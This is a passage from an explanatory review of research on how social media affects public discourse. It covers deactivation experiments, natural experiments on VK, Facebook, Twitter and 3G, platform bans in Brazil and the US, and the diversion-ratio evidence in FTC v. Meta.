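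Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker (2023), in *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*, repeated the experiment in Cyprus, which is divided between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. They found no significant overall effect on attitudes towards the other group. The link with people's offline surroundings appeared again, but only among the 2021 participants.

The Bosnian result is therefore weak evidence that Facebook improves ethnic relations. It is a better reason to doubt that leaving a platform always makes people more tolerant, because conversation offline can be more one-sided than a feed. Arceneaux and colleagues calculated an average effect on polarization of about zero across the deactivation studies, but that average combines American feelings about parties with Bosnian feelings about ethnic groups, and the estimates point in opposite directions.

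### What a few weeks away can't reveal

Most participants had used Facebook for years before they left, and they kept the opinions they had formed there. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten years of use widened a woman's thermometer gap by 10 points, and that this effect fades by 5% a month once she quits. After five weeks, her gap would have narrowed by about 0.6 points. If the standard deviation is 25 points, that is about 0.02 standard deviations, which even the 2020 experiment was too small to detect reliably. One would therefore expect a result near zero after five weeks whether or not Facebook had widened her gap.

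Short absences can exaggerate some effects too. People who know they will be back in a month have little reason to subscribe to a newspaper or find another way to follow local politics. Allcott and colleagues note that the loss of news knowledge might shrink if people stayed away longer and found other sources.

The participants were also unusual. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited in 2020 completed the experiment, and all of them were willing to leave for $25 a week. The researchers weighted their results to match ordinary users on traits such as race, party and education, but they could not adjust for whatever makes someone willing to give up Facebook for money. Asimovic and colleagues add that people who use Facebook to spread hatred would probably not volunteer for a study by an American university. The American experiments studied adults, so their results are a poor guide to how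 a ban like Australia's affects children.

Average effects can also hide effects on heavy users. In the 2020 experiment, staying on Facebook made participants with above-median use less likely to see the election as legitimate, although it had no effect on average. The experiment ended on election day, before most of the false claims about the result had spread, so it might have found larger effects if it had continued into January.

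The largest gap is the one Felton describes. Someone who leaves a platform on their own is still affected by everyone else's use of it. Arceneaux and colleagues suggest paying groups of friends to leave together, which would capture some of these spillovers. It still wouldn't show what happens when a whole country loses a platform, because a few dozen friends leaving would give newspapers and political parties no reason to change their behaviour.

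*Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a much broader experiment, now under way, in which people in 23 countries are to reduce their social media use for two weeks. The researchers expect more than 8,000 participants and will measure news knowledge, exposure to online hostility, attitudes towards other groups, and well-being. They will also test whether the effects depend on a country's income, inequality and level of democracy, which matters because most earlier studies took place in the United States and Western Europe.

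*Nature* provisionally accepted Rathje and colleagues' plan before the main data collection, so they can't choose their analysis after seeing the results, and a disappointing finding should still get published. They scheduled data collection to run throughout 2026, and no results had appeared by early December. They have also withheld the results of their pilot studies in three countries because they want academics and the public to predict the outcome first.

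## Studies of whole populations as social media spread

Social media reached some towns earlier than others, often by accident, and researchers have used these differences to study what happens when many people in one place take it up together. They compare whole communities with others that had less social media or none, so the results can include spillovers from one person to another.

### Why adding up individuals can give the wrong answer

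*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) compares experiments on individual users to a badly designed test of a power grid. Engineers who suspect that surges in demand cause blackouts raise demand at a few randomly chosen substations. The rest of the grid compensates, nothing fails, and the engineers conclude that surges are harmless. If they overload enough substations, the whole grid fails, including the control substations, and the engineers still see no effect because the two groups look the same.

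A simple equation shows what an experiment on individuals can miss:

outcome = a + b(own use) + c(average use)

The outcome could be a person's thermometer gap. Own use is 1 for a user and 0 for a non-user, and average use is the share of people on the platform. In that case, a is the gap in a world without the platform, b is the effect of a person's own use, and c is the effect of everybody using it, which also applies to non-users.

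In an invented example, a is 40 points, b is 1 and c is 5. If everyone uses the platform, the gap is 46 points. If one woman quits, average use hardly changes, so her gap falls only to 45, and an experiment would estimate b, an effect of one point. If the platform had never arrived, her gap would be 40, so the platform's full effect is b + c, or six points.

The spillover, c, could also be negative. People who meet reasonable opponents online might pass on a kinder impression of them to relatives who aren't on the platform. If c were −5, the gap would be 36 with the platform and 40 without it, but the gap for anyone who quit alone would still narrow by a point. The experiment would make the platform look divisive even though, overall, it had brought people closer. Spillovers are therefore a reason to be less sure of what the experiments show, but not, by themselves, a reason to think the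 true harm is larger.

Comparing whole towns gets closer to b + c, but it misses any spillover that reaches every town equally. Suppose 2 of the 5 points come from neighbours and the other 3 from national television and politicians changing their behaviour because of the platform. If 60% of people use the platform in one town and 40% in another, the national part is the same in both and cancels out. The average gaps differ by (1 + 2) × 0.2, or 0.6 points. Dividing by 0.2, the difference in use, gives an estimate of 3 points, which is more than the experiment found but half the true effect.

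The equation also assumes that every additional user adds the same amount. That isn't true of power grids and doesn't seem to be true of protests.

### Protest in Russia

VKontakte (VK), a Russian social network similar to Facebook, began in October 2006 among students at Saint Petersburg State University. Its founder, Pavel Durov, who graduated that year, invited them through a university forum and approved each account. The students drew in friends and relatives at home, so towns that had sent many students to the university while Durov was there got VK early and still had more users in 2011.

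Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, used this accident to compare 625 Russian cities. A city that sends many students to Saint Petersburg may be unusual in other ways, so they adjusted for how many each city had sent several years before and after Durov studied there. After that adjustment, differences in how many of Durov's contemporaries came from each city should be mostly luck.

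In December 2011, reports of fraud in a parliamentary election set off the largest protest movement in Russia since the Soviet collapse. On the first weekend after the election, 133 of the 625 cities studied had a demonstration. A 10% increase in users of VK, a Russian social network (say, from 200 to 220 per thousand residents), made a protest 4.6 percentage points more likely and increased the number of protesters by 19%. VK use in 2011 did not predict which cities had protested in 1987–1992, 1997–2002 or 2005, before VK existed, so it's unlikely that VK had simply caught on in cities already prone to protest.

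Enikolopov and colleagues conclude that VK did this mainly by making it easier for people who were already angry to organize. It doesn't seem to have turned people against the government. VK increased the vote for the government's side in 2008, 2011 and 2012, and in a survey a few weeks before the 2011 election, people in cities with more VK users were less likely to say they were ready to protest. The effect on protests was larger in bigger cities, where organizing is harder. Among larger cities with the same total number of users, those whose users were split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests. People on both networks were discussing the fraud, so a split audience would have been just as well informed, but its members couldn't all join the same event page.

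VK also affected protests only in cities where its use had passed a certain level. In the researchers' model, non-users also become more likely to protest, because a demonstration is more worthwhile when others turn up. That would be a positive spillover on participation, but the data count protesters by city and don't show how many used VK. An experiment that gave accounts to a few people in a city below that level would probably have found no effect on protests.

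This is stronger evidence that social media mobilizes people than the deactivation experiments provide, since most of the participation those experiments measured was online. The protesters also had a real grievance, since the ruling party's vote share was 11 percentage points lower on average at polling stations with randomly assigned independent observers. But the movement achieved nothing tangible, and the authorities charged more than 30 activists after clashes in May 2012. They also began to censor social media, largely in response to the protests. Enikolopov and colleagues found no evidence that VK had increased political polarization.

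### Hate crime in Russia and Germany

Social media can also help people organize violence. In *Social Media and Xenophobia*, Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019) studied ethnic hatred by combining the same student data with records of hate crimes from 2007 to 2015 collected by SOVA, an independent Russian organization. They used each city's 2003 vote for Rodina, a xenophobic party, to measure how nationalist the city was before VK. In cities where Rodina had done best, 10% more VK users led to 21.7% more hate crimes, but VK had no effect where the party had little support. The result was stronger for crimes with several attackers, which suggests that VK helped people plan attacks together.

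The researchers also wanted to know whether VK had changed attitudes, but few people will admit to a stranger that they dislike other ethnic groups. So in 2018 they surveyed more than 4,000 people in 124 cities using a list experiment. Some respondents saw a list of harmless statements, and others saw the same list plus one about feeling annoyance or dislike towards some ethnicities. Everyone reported only how many statements they agreed with. If the averages were 2.0 and 2.3, for example, about 30% of the second group must have agreed with the extra statement, although nobody could tell which people had.

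By this measure, a 10% increase in VK users raised the share of people with hostile attitudes by 9.5%, for example from 30% to about 33%. VK had no significant effect on answers to direct questions, so an ordinary survey would have missed the change. The researchers' explanation is that VK made more people xenophobic and also made them more reluctant to say so. Such reluctance is probably less of a problem for research on American partisans, who rarely seem embarrassed to say they dislike the other party.

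In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2019), Müller and Schwarz studied a much shorter period in Germany, which took in about a million refugees in 2015 and 2016. They matched 3,335 anti-refugee incidents, including 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson, to 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks. They measured circulating hostility by counting posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. In weeks with more of these posts, attacks increased more in places where more people used Facebook.

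High-use places may differ in other ways that explain this, so Müller and Schwarz also looked at weeks with major Facebook outages and at hundreds of local internet failures. The extra attacks in high-use places disappeared during both. The pattern also held when they measured Facebook use by activity on Nutella's page, whose fans have no particular politics. AfD posts on other subjects, such as the European Union, did not predict attacks.

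Using outages as a test is clever, but the evidence is rather limited. There was about one incident for every 150 municipality-weeks, so a few hundred local internet failures would ordinarily coincide with only two or three incidents. The Facebook outages covered the whole country and so could coincide with many more, but they fell in only about nine of the 111 weeks, and those weeks may have been unusual for other reasons.

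Bursztyn and colleagues raise a different objection, that Facebook might have changed only the timing of attacks. If an angry week online leads a man to attack a refugee shelter in May instead of June, the weekly figures will show an effect but the yearly total won't change. A German law that requires large platforms to remove hateful posts within 24 hours helps with this problem because its effects lasted longer than a week. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022) found that the law reduced both toxic posts by far-right users and anti-refugee hate crimes in towns with more far-right Facebook users. They compare two versions of Facebook, so their study is evidence of avoidable harm but doesn't show what Germany would have been like without the platform.

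Müller and Schwarz think Facebook spreads hatred that has other sources. This fits the Russian finding that VK increased hate crime only where nationalism was already strong. Hate crimes aren't among the five measures of public discourse used here, but they are a more serious harm than a change of a few degrees on a feeling thermometer, and they affect people who may never have used the platform. Together, the findings from the two countries are fairly good evidence that social media has caused some violence, although the size of the effect is much less certain.

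### Votes in the United States and trust in governments

Twitter's early spread in the United States also depended partly on chance. The company promoted itself at South by Southwest, a festival in Texas, in March 2007, and counties where more of the festival's followers joined Twitter that month still had more users years later. In *The Effect of Social Media on Elections*, Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz (2024) compared these counties with ones whose festival followers had joined earlier. They estimate that a 10% increase in Twitter users lowered Donald Trump's vote share by 0.2 percentage points in both 2016 and 2020. They found no clear effect on earlier presidential elections or on races for Congress, including those held on the same days as Trump's elections.

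The change came mostly from independents and moderates. Fujiwara and colleagues suggest that they were reacting to Trump's tweets, to the mostly critical tweets about him, or to both. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranked feed moved some users to the right in 2023, so the direction of a platform's political influence seems to depend on who posts there and who owns it.

In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019) combined surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017 with maps of 3G coverage, the first mobile networks fast enough for browsing and video. In an average region, 39% of residents gained access over the decade. This lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%, and made people 1.4 points more likely to think the government was corrupt. The researchers got similar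 results when they used the frequency of lightning strikes to predict coverage. Lightning damages equipment and slows construction, but it has no obvious connection to opinions about the government.

Much of this fall in trust may reflect a gain in knowledge rather than a harm, since people seem to have learned something true about their governments. Trust fell only where the internet was uncensored, and it fell further where the government controlled the traditional press. Real corruption scandals also changed people's perceptions more in regions with 3G. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G increased approval of the government.

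The European election results are harder to see as a gain. As 3G spread in an average region over the decade, governing parties lost 4.7 percentage points, right-wing populists gained 4.6 and left-wing populists gained 3.6. Other opposition parties gained nothing. If voters had simply learned that their governments were bad, one would expect some to turn to the ordinary opposition, and Guriev and colleagues say they can't fully explain why this didn't happen. Turnout also fell by two points, which is a loss whatever one thinks of populists.

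### What these studies isolate

None of these studies compares a place that has social media with one that has none. In 2011, for example, 88% of Russian internet users had an account on a social network, so a city with few VK users probably had plenty of people on Odnoklassniki, a Russian rival. The studies also differ in whether they separate a platform's effects from those of the internet in general, and whether users had a ranked feed.

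| Study | What differed between places or weeks | Does it isolate social media? | Was the feed ranked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enikolopov and colleagues | Number of VK users | Yes, one network | Probably not |
| Bursztyn and colleagues | Number of VK users | Yes, one network | Probably not during most of the hate-crime data; optional by the 2018 survey |
| Müller and Schwarz | Facebook use, Facebook outages and internet failures | Facebook outages do; internet failures don't by themselves | Yes |
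| Fujiwara and colleagues | Number of Twitter users | Yes, one network | Not in 2008 or 2012; yes by the 2016 election |
| Guriev and colleagues | Mobile internet coverage | No | Some feeds were, but the study didn't measure this |

When VK announced its "Smart Feed", which put the most relevant posts first, it described the feature as new. By VK's own account, website users still had to turn it on themselves after a redesign in 2016. The 2011 protests and most of the hate crimes therefore probably took place without engagement ranking. This means that a social network can bring people out to protest, or help them attack minorities, through groups, event pages and ordinary posts even without a recommendation feed, and that switching to a chronological feed would not remove these effects.

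Facebook already ranked posts by relevance during the German study (Bailey, 2016, *Instagram says it will show posts in order of 'relevance'*). But Müller and Schwarz compared Facebook with no Facebook, so we can't tell from their study whether ranking made the attacks more likely.

Trump's candidacy explains the Twitter results better than ranking does. Twitter's timeline was strictly chronological until early 2016, according to Fortune (2016), and the platform had no clear effect on presidential elections before that year. This timing makes the results more promising for critics of ranking, but Twitter also had fewer users before 2016, and Trump wasn't a candidate. Twitter had no clear effect on congressional results in 2016 and 2020, although those candidates appeared on the same ranked platform.

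The mobile internet study is the least direct evidence about feeds, since a new 3G mast brings news websites and WhatsApp as well as Facebook. Guriev and colleagues cite two pieces of research that help separate their effects. Before social media took off, broadband in Germany, Britain and Italy reduced turnout without significantly helping any party, but from 2008 it helped the populist Five Star Movement in Italy. This suggests social media had an additional effect, although the financial crisis began at about the same time. Another study found that after Facebook added a language to its site, protests increased in countries where people speak that language.

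### A review of nearly 500 studies

Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed almost 500 studies of digital media and politics. Many found that heavier social media users take part in politics more and know more about it, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who include Lorenz-Spreen. At least as many found links with polarization and the success of populist parties. The benefits appeared more often in autocracies and emerging democracies, and the harms were more pronounced in established democracies.

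Guriev and colleagues' results suggest a reason for this difference. If the state runs the television news, uncensored mobile internet may be the only way to learn about government corruption. People in a country with a free press already have other ways to find out, so the internet adds less.

The review shows which outcomes go with social media use, but most of its studies report correlations, so, like the Gallup survey of heavy users, they can't separate cause from effect. Five hundred studies with this weakness are not much better than fifty, because they could all be wrong in the same direction.

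Bak-Coleman and colleagues put more weight on natural experiments, which they say show a fairly consistent and worrying pattern of more hate crime, lower trust, and more polarization and populism. The evidence is strongest for hate crime and less clear for the rest. Trust fell partly because people learned about real corruption, and VK had no detectable effect on political polarization.

They also acknowledge the limits of natural experiments. The estimates apply to places where an accident changed how many people joined, and those places may not be typical. The estimates are also valid only if the accident had no effect on politics except through the platform. Once nearly everyone has an account, few places are left to compare, so this method can't easily be repeated for today's feeds.

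Bak-Coleman and colleagues say the question of whether the world would be better off without social media is unanswerable, and useless for policy because nobody is going to abolish it. They would rather study particular designs, which is sensible advice for a regulator. But whether a platform caused hate crimes still matters for judging what its owners did, and the natural experiments have answered part of that question.

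### The sceptics' case

In *Scapegoating the Algorithm*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, the philosopher Dan Williams argues that America's political problems mostly have older and deeper causes than social media, though he accepts that platforms may speed up some bad trends. His evidence comes from patterns over time, between age groups and between countries. Critics usually reply that social media can affect people who never use it by changing politicians and the news, which is a much better reply to some of his points than to others.

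Polarization in the United States began to rise decades before Facebook launched in 2004. Williams traces it to the realignment of the parties over civil rights, and then to the end in 1987 of a rule requiring broadcasters to treat controversial topics fairly, followed by partisan talk radio and cable news. Social media couldn't have caused that early rise, even through spillovers, because the platforms didn't exist yet. But the early rise shows only that something else was polarizing Americans before 2004. To know whether social media added to polarization, we would have to know how fast polarization would have grown after that without social media. If it kept growing at the old rate, social media could be an important cause only if the older causes had weakened at about the same time, which would be quite a coincidence.

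The most direct challenge to the idea that social media use drives polarization comes from comparing age groups. Williams cites a 2017 study by the economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, which found that polarization between 1996 and 2016 grew most among older Americans, the group least likely to use social media. If people's own use were the main cause, polarization should have grown most among the young.

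Spillovers could explain this in principle. An older man who has never used Twitter may watch a cable channel whose presenters use it heavily, and vote for a senator who has learned there that insults get attention. In terms of the equation, b could be small and c large. But spillovers that affected everyone equally wouldn't explain why polarization rose more among the old. They would have to affect older people more, probably because older people watch more television news. That is plausible, but the explanation then depends on cable news, which was partisan before Twitter existed. The 20-year period also began eight years before Facebook did, so some of the increase can't be due to any of these platforms.

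Some evidence supports the first step in this chain. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite Frimer and others, who measured a 23% increase in incivility among American politicians and attributed part of it to the approval their rude tweets received. Bursztyn and colleagues cite studies in which social media changed what traditional news outlets report. Evidence is missing for the second step, in which ruder politicians and different news make non-users more hostile. Researchers could look for it by comparing people without accounts in places where local politicians and newspapers took up Twitter early with those in places where they took it up late.

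Until someone does, a large effect remains possible, but the reply gives little reason to believe in one. If the spillover reaches the whole country equally, comparisons between Americans can't provide evidence for or against it.

Comparisons between countries can capture national spillovers, but their results are mixed. Williams cites another study led by Boxell, which measured affective polarization in twelve wealthy democracies over four decades. Polarization rose most in the United States and fell in half of the countries, including during the years when social media became common. French or German politicians can learn from Twitter as easily as American ones, so spillovers alone don't explain the difference between countries.

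Polarization could have fallen even if social media increased it. If other changes reduced the thermometer gap by eight points and social media increased it by three, the gap would still fall by five. But anyone who thinks social media greatly increased polarization everywhere has to explain what reduced it by even more in six countries over the same period.

Williams also points to research by the political scientist Joseph Uscinski and colleagues, who looked for an increase in belief in conspiracy theories in the social media era and found none. Spillovers can't explain this result, because a national trend already includes them. Someone who still thinks social media increased these beliefs would have to argue that they would otherwise have declined, and it isn't clear why they would have.

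Williams's argument about the political right is weaker. He says that false beliefs and distrust of experts are concentrated among American conservatives, and asks how platforms that run the same software for everyone could be responsible. But the same software can affect people differently. VK was the same website in every Russian city, yet it increased hate crime only where nationalists were already strong. Social media might likewise have made politics more hostile in countries that were already dividing, such as the United States, and had little effect elsewhere. This would fit the mixed results between countries, but it would also mean the platforms were only part of the cause.

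## What users do when a platform is banned or shut down

A ban or shutdown takes a platform away from everyone at once, unlike an experiment that pays individuals to leave, so a user's friends and the politicians and journalists they follow have to find somewhere else too. The comparison is with the same society soon after the platform disappears, when rival platforms are already available to its users.

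### Brazil's ban on X

On 30 August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court ordered a block on X that affected about 40 million users. X had refused to remove accounts that the court accused of spreading misinformation, and had no legal representative in the country. The court lifted the ban on 8 October, after the company complied.

Some people kept using X despite the ban. They did so even though the court had threatened high daily fines for anyone who reached it through a virtual private network (VPN), which gets around website blocks, according to FIRE, an American free-speech organization. *Após queda no volume de postagens, debate político no X retoma ao*, from the research centre FGV Comunicação Rio, reports that users published an average of 616,000 posts a day about Brazilian politics in the month before the ban. In the ban's first week, about 82,000 accounts published 140,000 a day. Political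 posting therefore continued at between a fifth and a quarter of its earlier volume, although some of it may have come from Brazilians abroad.

Most of those who kept posting were on the right. Ventura, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *The Partisan Effects of Social Media Bans*, estimated the politics of 7,471 politically engaged users from the news sites they had shared before the ban, then followed their posts from June to December 2024. They used an event study, which tracks how the gap between two groups changes around an event. Their model allowed for each user's normal level of activity and for anything that affected all users on a given day. The main result is a ratio of two changes:

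(right-leaning posts during the ban ÷ right-leaning posts in June) ÷ (left-leaning posts during the ban ÷ left-leaning posts in June) = 5.8

If users on the left and right had both averaged ten posts a day in June, and the left's average had then fallen to one, the right's would have fallen to 5.8. The figure therefore means that posting fell much less on the right, not that it increased.

Ventura and colleagues think obeying the ban became a way to show respect for the court, while evading it became a way to show loyalty to the right. X also became less useful to people whose political allies had left. This partisan split probably wouldn't happen with every ban. *Echo Chambers After the Ban* (2025), an earlier version of the study by Ventura, Barrie and colleagues, cites research that found no partisan difference in who complied with Ukraine's 2017 block of VKontakte. In Brazil, the court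 was already in conflict with supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro, some of whom had stormed its building in January 2023.

About 9% of the users in the study never came back to X, and right-leaning users still dominated the platform at the end of the year. Ventura and colleagues call this a ratchet because users leave or stay along party lines and the sorting doesn't fully reverse when the ban ends. The true share who never came back may be higher than 9% because the researchers couldn't collect posts from deleted accounts.

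It is less clear how much X itself changed. According to another reader's notes on the study, also titled *The partisan effects of social media bans*, the right's share of likes was about 73% before the ban, 90% during it and 80% afterwards. But the same notes report that the political slant of the news people shared returned almost to its earlier position. Some of the lasting difference may also be unrelated to the ban. Donald Trump won the US election in November, and FGV Comunicação Rio found many posts linking his victory to Bolsonaro's prospects, so the Brazilian right may have had more to post about.

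Many of those who left X during Brazil's 2024 ban went to Bluesky. *A Blue Start* (2025), which describes a dataset of Bluesky's users and their connections, shows a spike in new accounts when the ban began. *Discourse Dynamics on X and Bluesky Amid Brazil’s 2024 Environmental and Political-Digital*, by Licurgo, Souza and colleagues, compares posts about Brazil's droughts, floods and fires. In its data, likes on Bluesky rose by 800% during the ban. The most prominent accounts on Bluesky belonged to government bodies, left-leaning politicians and progressive media, while conservative politicians and outlets were prominent on X.

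Bluesky's posts about the fires were 6.7% less toxic than X's and 16.2% more positive. The difference in toxicity is fairly small, and it could come from who joined Bluesky rather than from the platform itself, because Licurgo and colleagues did not follow the same users from one platform to the other. X also had about fifteen times as many of these posts over the five months studied, so most of the online argument stayed on X, at least when Brazilians could use it.

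If the two sides stop meeting, they have fewer chances to insult each other or to learn what the other side thinks. Hostility could fall while people's perception of their opponents gets worse. These studies measured posts, links and likes, so they can't show whether either happened.

### Parler and Gettr

Closing a smaller platform may do little if its users can move to others like it. Parler, a social network popular with conspiracy theorists and far-right extremists, had about 2.3 million daily users. Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January 2021, five days after the attack on the US Capitol, and it stayed offline until 25 February.

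*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used records from Americans who had agreed to let the Nielsen Company track their phones or computers. It compared changes in Parler users' behaviour with changes among similar people who used other fringe sites. On phones, the chance that a Parler user visited Parler on a given day fell by 17.6 percentage points, but the chance of visiting another fringe platform, such as Gab, Rumble or Telegram, rose by 15.9 points. The pattern on computers was similar. Total use of fringe platforms did not change significantly.

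The study measured visits, so it can't show whether people read or wrote worse things at the new sites. It also took place during exceptional political unrest, when many people were looking for such material. Closing one platform in a quieter month might disperse its users more effectively.

Removing particular people or groups from a large platform seems to work better than banning or shutting down a whole platform. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues report that earlier research on such removals found less harm overall but more harmful behaviour among those who stayed active. Both can be true. Suppose a large platform removes a forum with 1,000 posts a day, 100 of them hateful, and its most committed members rebuild it elsewhere with 300 posts a day, 60 of them hateful. The share of hateful posts has doubled from 10% to 20%, but there are 40 fewer hateful posts a day, and far fewer outsiders will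 come across them.

The fall in reach probably matters more for most people's experience of public discourse, but the smaller, angrier forum could raise the risk of violence. VK seems to have increased hate crime in Russia partly by helping people organize, and a few hundred committed members are enough to organize.

Gettr, a close copy of Twitter launched in July 2021, attracted many people whom Twitter had banned. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) compared 454 of them with 1,588 Gettr users who could still use Twitter. On an average day, 53% of the banned users were active on Gettr. Of the others, 10% were active on Gettr and 69% on Twitter. Even people who sympathized with Gettr seem to have preferred the larger platform if they could use it. When the podcaster Joe Rogan joined Gettr in January 2022, many of his supporters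 followed. When he quit ten days later, many of them left too, but the banned users stayed.

On Gettr, users banned from Twitter were not significantly more toxic than people with accounts on both platforms. People with both accounts were more toxic on Twitter than on Gettr. Their most toxic tweets tended to mention accounts they disagreed with, which were easier to find on Twitter. This is modest evidence against the idea that bans always make people more extreme. The researchers had no record of how the banned users had behaved on Twitter, so they couldn't test whether those users had changed.

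Politeness is also a poor measure of extremity, because users who all believe an election was stolen can discuss it politely. Claims of election fraud were more prominent on Gettr than in the tweets of people who used both platforms. Mekacher and colleagues warn that bans can strengthen poorly regulated alternatives, and they point to changes in Gettr's Portuguese-language network before the January 2023 riots in Brasília. The timing is worrying, but it isn't evidence that Gettr helped cause the riots.

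### Leaving TikTok alone or with everyone else

People also choose a replacement partly by guessing where others will go. In early January 2025, TikTok users didn't know whether a US ban due to begin on the 19th would take effect. (TikTok went offline for about 14 hours before President Trump postponed enforcement.) *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) used this uncertainty to compare being the only person to lose TikTok with losing it when everyone else does too.

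The researchers assigned each of 900 American TikTok users, aged 18 to 27, to Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat. Participants named the smallest payment they would accept to give up that app for four weeks in three cases: if TikTok stayed available, if they alone had left TikTok, and if the government had banned it for everyone. Someone who wants more money to give up Instagram once TikTok is gone probably sees Instagram as a replacement.

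To encourage honest answers, the researchers told participants that one in ten of them would actually be selected to take part. A computer would then draw a random offer, and any selected participant whose stated price was below it would be paid the full offer for leaving the app. Overstating the price could not raise the payment, but it could make a participant miss an offer they would have been happy to accept.

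The table gives the percentage of participants who valued each app more under the first condition named, minus the percentage who valued it less.

| App | Left TikTok alone, against keeping it | TikTok banned, against keeping it | TikTok banned, against leaving alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | +13.9 | +48.1 | +25.0 |
| YouTube | +24.4 | +41.8 | +16.0 |
| Snapchat | −0.7 (not significant) | +14.8 | +15.5 |

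Snapchat is mainly a messaging app, so it is little use to someone who has lost access to TikTok's videos while their friends still watch them. If all their friends have lost TikTok too, they may talk more on Snapchat instead. In a follow-up survey of 601 TikTok users, most of those asked about Snapchat said that friends moving there would matter most, while most of those asked about YouTube said that video creators moving there would matter most.

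Participants also expected to spend more time on phone games if only they left TikTok, and more on other social media if everybody left. This calls for caution in applying the deactivation experiments to bans. Someone who quits alone may get more of a break from social media than a ban would provide, because a ban makes rival apps more attractive.

These were predictions, and people are often wrong about how they will spend their time. Bursztyn and colleagues also measured actual behaviour, using a two-week challenge at the University of Chicago in which 808 students agreed to limit their combined time on TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day. Among the 106 students with usable phone records, time on the two apps fell by 32 minutes a day and time on other social apps rose by 27. That is a replacement rate of 86%, compared with about 40% when people left only Facebook or only Instagram in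 the 2020 experiment.

The 86% figure is hard to trust. There was no control group, and the students added about 45 minutes a day across their other apps, 13 minutes more than they had saved. Replacement can't explain the extra time, so something else must have increased their phone use, and may have increased their use of other social apps too. Bursztyn also founded the company that ran the challenge, and he and Matthew Gentzkow both hold shares in it. The experiment with 900 users is much better evidence that it matters whether others leave too.

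### Collective traps

People may turn to other apps partly because they fear missing out, rather than because they enjoy them. Bursztyn and other economists have also studied this problem as a collective trap, in which people would want to be paid to leave a platform while others stay, but would prefer that nobody used it.

Take a student whose life with Instagram is worth $60 a month to her. If she quits alone, she misses invitations, and her life without it is worth only $20. If nobody had Instagram, her friends would make plans some other way, and that would be worth $80. (The figures are made up.) Her valuation depends on which alternative she considers:

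- Compared with quitting alone: 60 − 20 = $40
- Compared with nobody using Instagram: 60 − 80 = −$20

Suppose an Instagram user would turn down $30 to quit by herself because she would need at least $40, but would also pay up to $20 for the platform to disappear. An experiment that offers her money to leave would record a $40 benefit, even though the platform makes her worse off.

People who keep using a platform, or ask a high price to give it up, aren't necessarily glad it exists, though plenty of people would miss Instagram even if everybody else lost it too. Whether users are trapped on a platform also depends on what they want for themselves, which may have little to do with public discourse. A student might be happier without Instagram but know less about her city council.

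Banning one app might leave people feeling obliged to use others instead. In the follow-up survey, substantial shares of respondents expected to worry more about missing out on Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat if TikTok disappeared.

### Where the time went in FTC v. Meta

An American antitrust case depended largely on which apps people use instead of Facebook and Instagram. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Meta of having a monopoly in personal social networking, a market that it said included Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat but not TikTok or YouTube. Meta replied that it also competed with TikTok and YouTube for people's time. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta.

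He relied heavily on an experiment by Meta's economists, who tracked the phones of about 6,000 people and paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. The economists then calculated diversion ratios:

diversion ratio = extra time on the alternative ÷ time cut from the platform

*Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of the time people cut from Facebook and 29% of the time they cut from Instagram went offline. Only 6% of the Facebook time went to Instagram and Snapchat combined. More of the Facebook time went to games than to any other kind of app, while YouTube took the largest share of the Instagram time. The working paper was published in January 2026 by economists who had worked for Meta on the case.

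Their explanation is that people spend time rather than money on free apps, so any other activity that takes time can compete with them, even if it serves a quite different purpose. A person who gives up half an hour of Facebook might cook dinner instead.

The offline shares are higher than in the 2020 deactivation experiment, perhaps partly because that experiment took place during the pandemic. "Offline" here also means off the phone, so it could include watching television news.

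Clement Mulock, writing for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, argues that the experiments confuse filling time with replacing a product. In his example, someone who gets a puppy has to cut a daily gym session from two hours to one, but the puppy won't stop the gym from raising its fees. Similarly, someone who watches TikTok after leaving Facebook may not have found a replacement for posts by friends and family. Mulock also objects that the experiments show what people do at Meta's current level of advertising, which might already be higher than a competitive market would allow.

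The dispute has moved to an appeals court. The American Antitrust Institute (2026) argued in a brief that the judge had given Meta's experiments decisive weight. Six economics professors criticized his economic reasoning in another brief, according to their law firm, Constantine Cannon (2026). MLex's *Economists back Meta on appeal against US FTC monopolization claims* (2026) reports that other economists supported Meta and said the FTC couldn't dismiss the evidence of substitution without showing that Meta's prices were above market level. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the FTC was still pursuing its appeal in October 2026.

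Bursztyn and colleagues agree with the court that TikTok and YouTube belong in the same market as Meta's apps, and think experiments on individuals understate how easily people would switch between them. But their results suggest that games and other non-social activities would be weaker replacements if everyone left at once. The large share of time that went offline in the Meta experiment may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen if Facebook closed.

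The outcome of this argument hardly matters for public discourse, because a diversion ratio counts ten minutes of a YouTube cooking lesson the same as ten minutes of a YouTube conspiracy theorist. It also can't show what people lost when they left Facebook. Even someone who replaced every minute may have lost the only group where neighbours discussed the school closure, and the time that others didn't replace may have contained only insults.

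Goodman and colleagues also estimate that the average user benefits by about $3.40 a day from Facebook and $2.10 from Instagram. These estimates rely on payments to individuals who cut back while most other people kept using the platforms, so they would be much the same if many users were in a collective trap.

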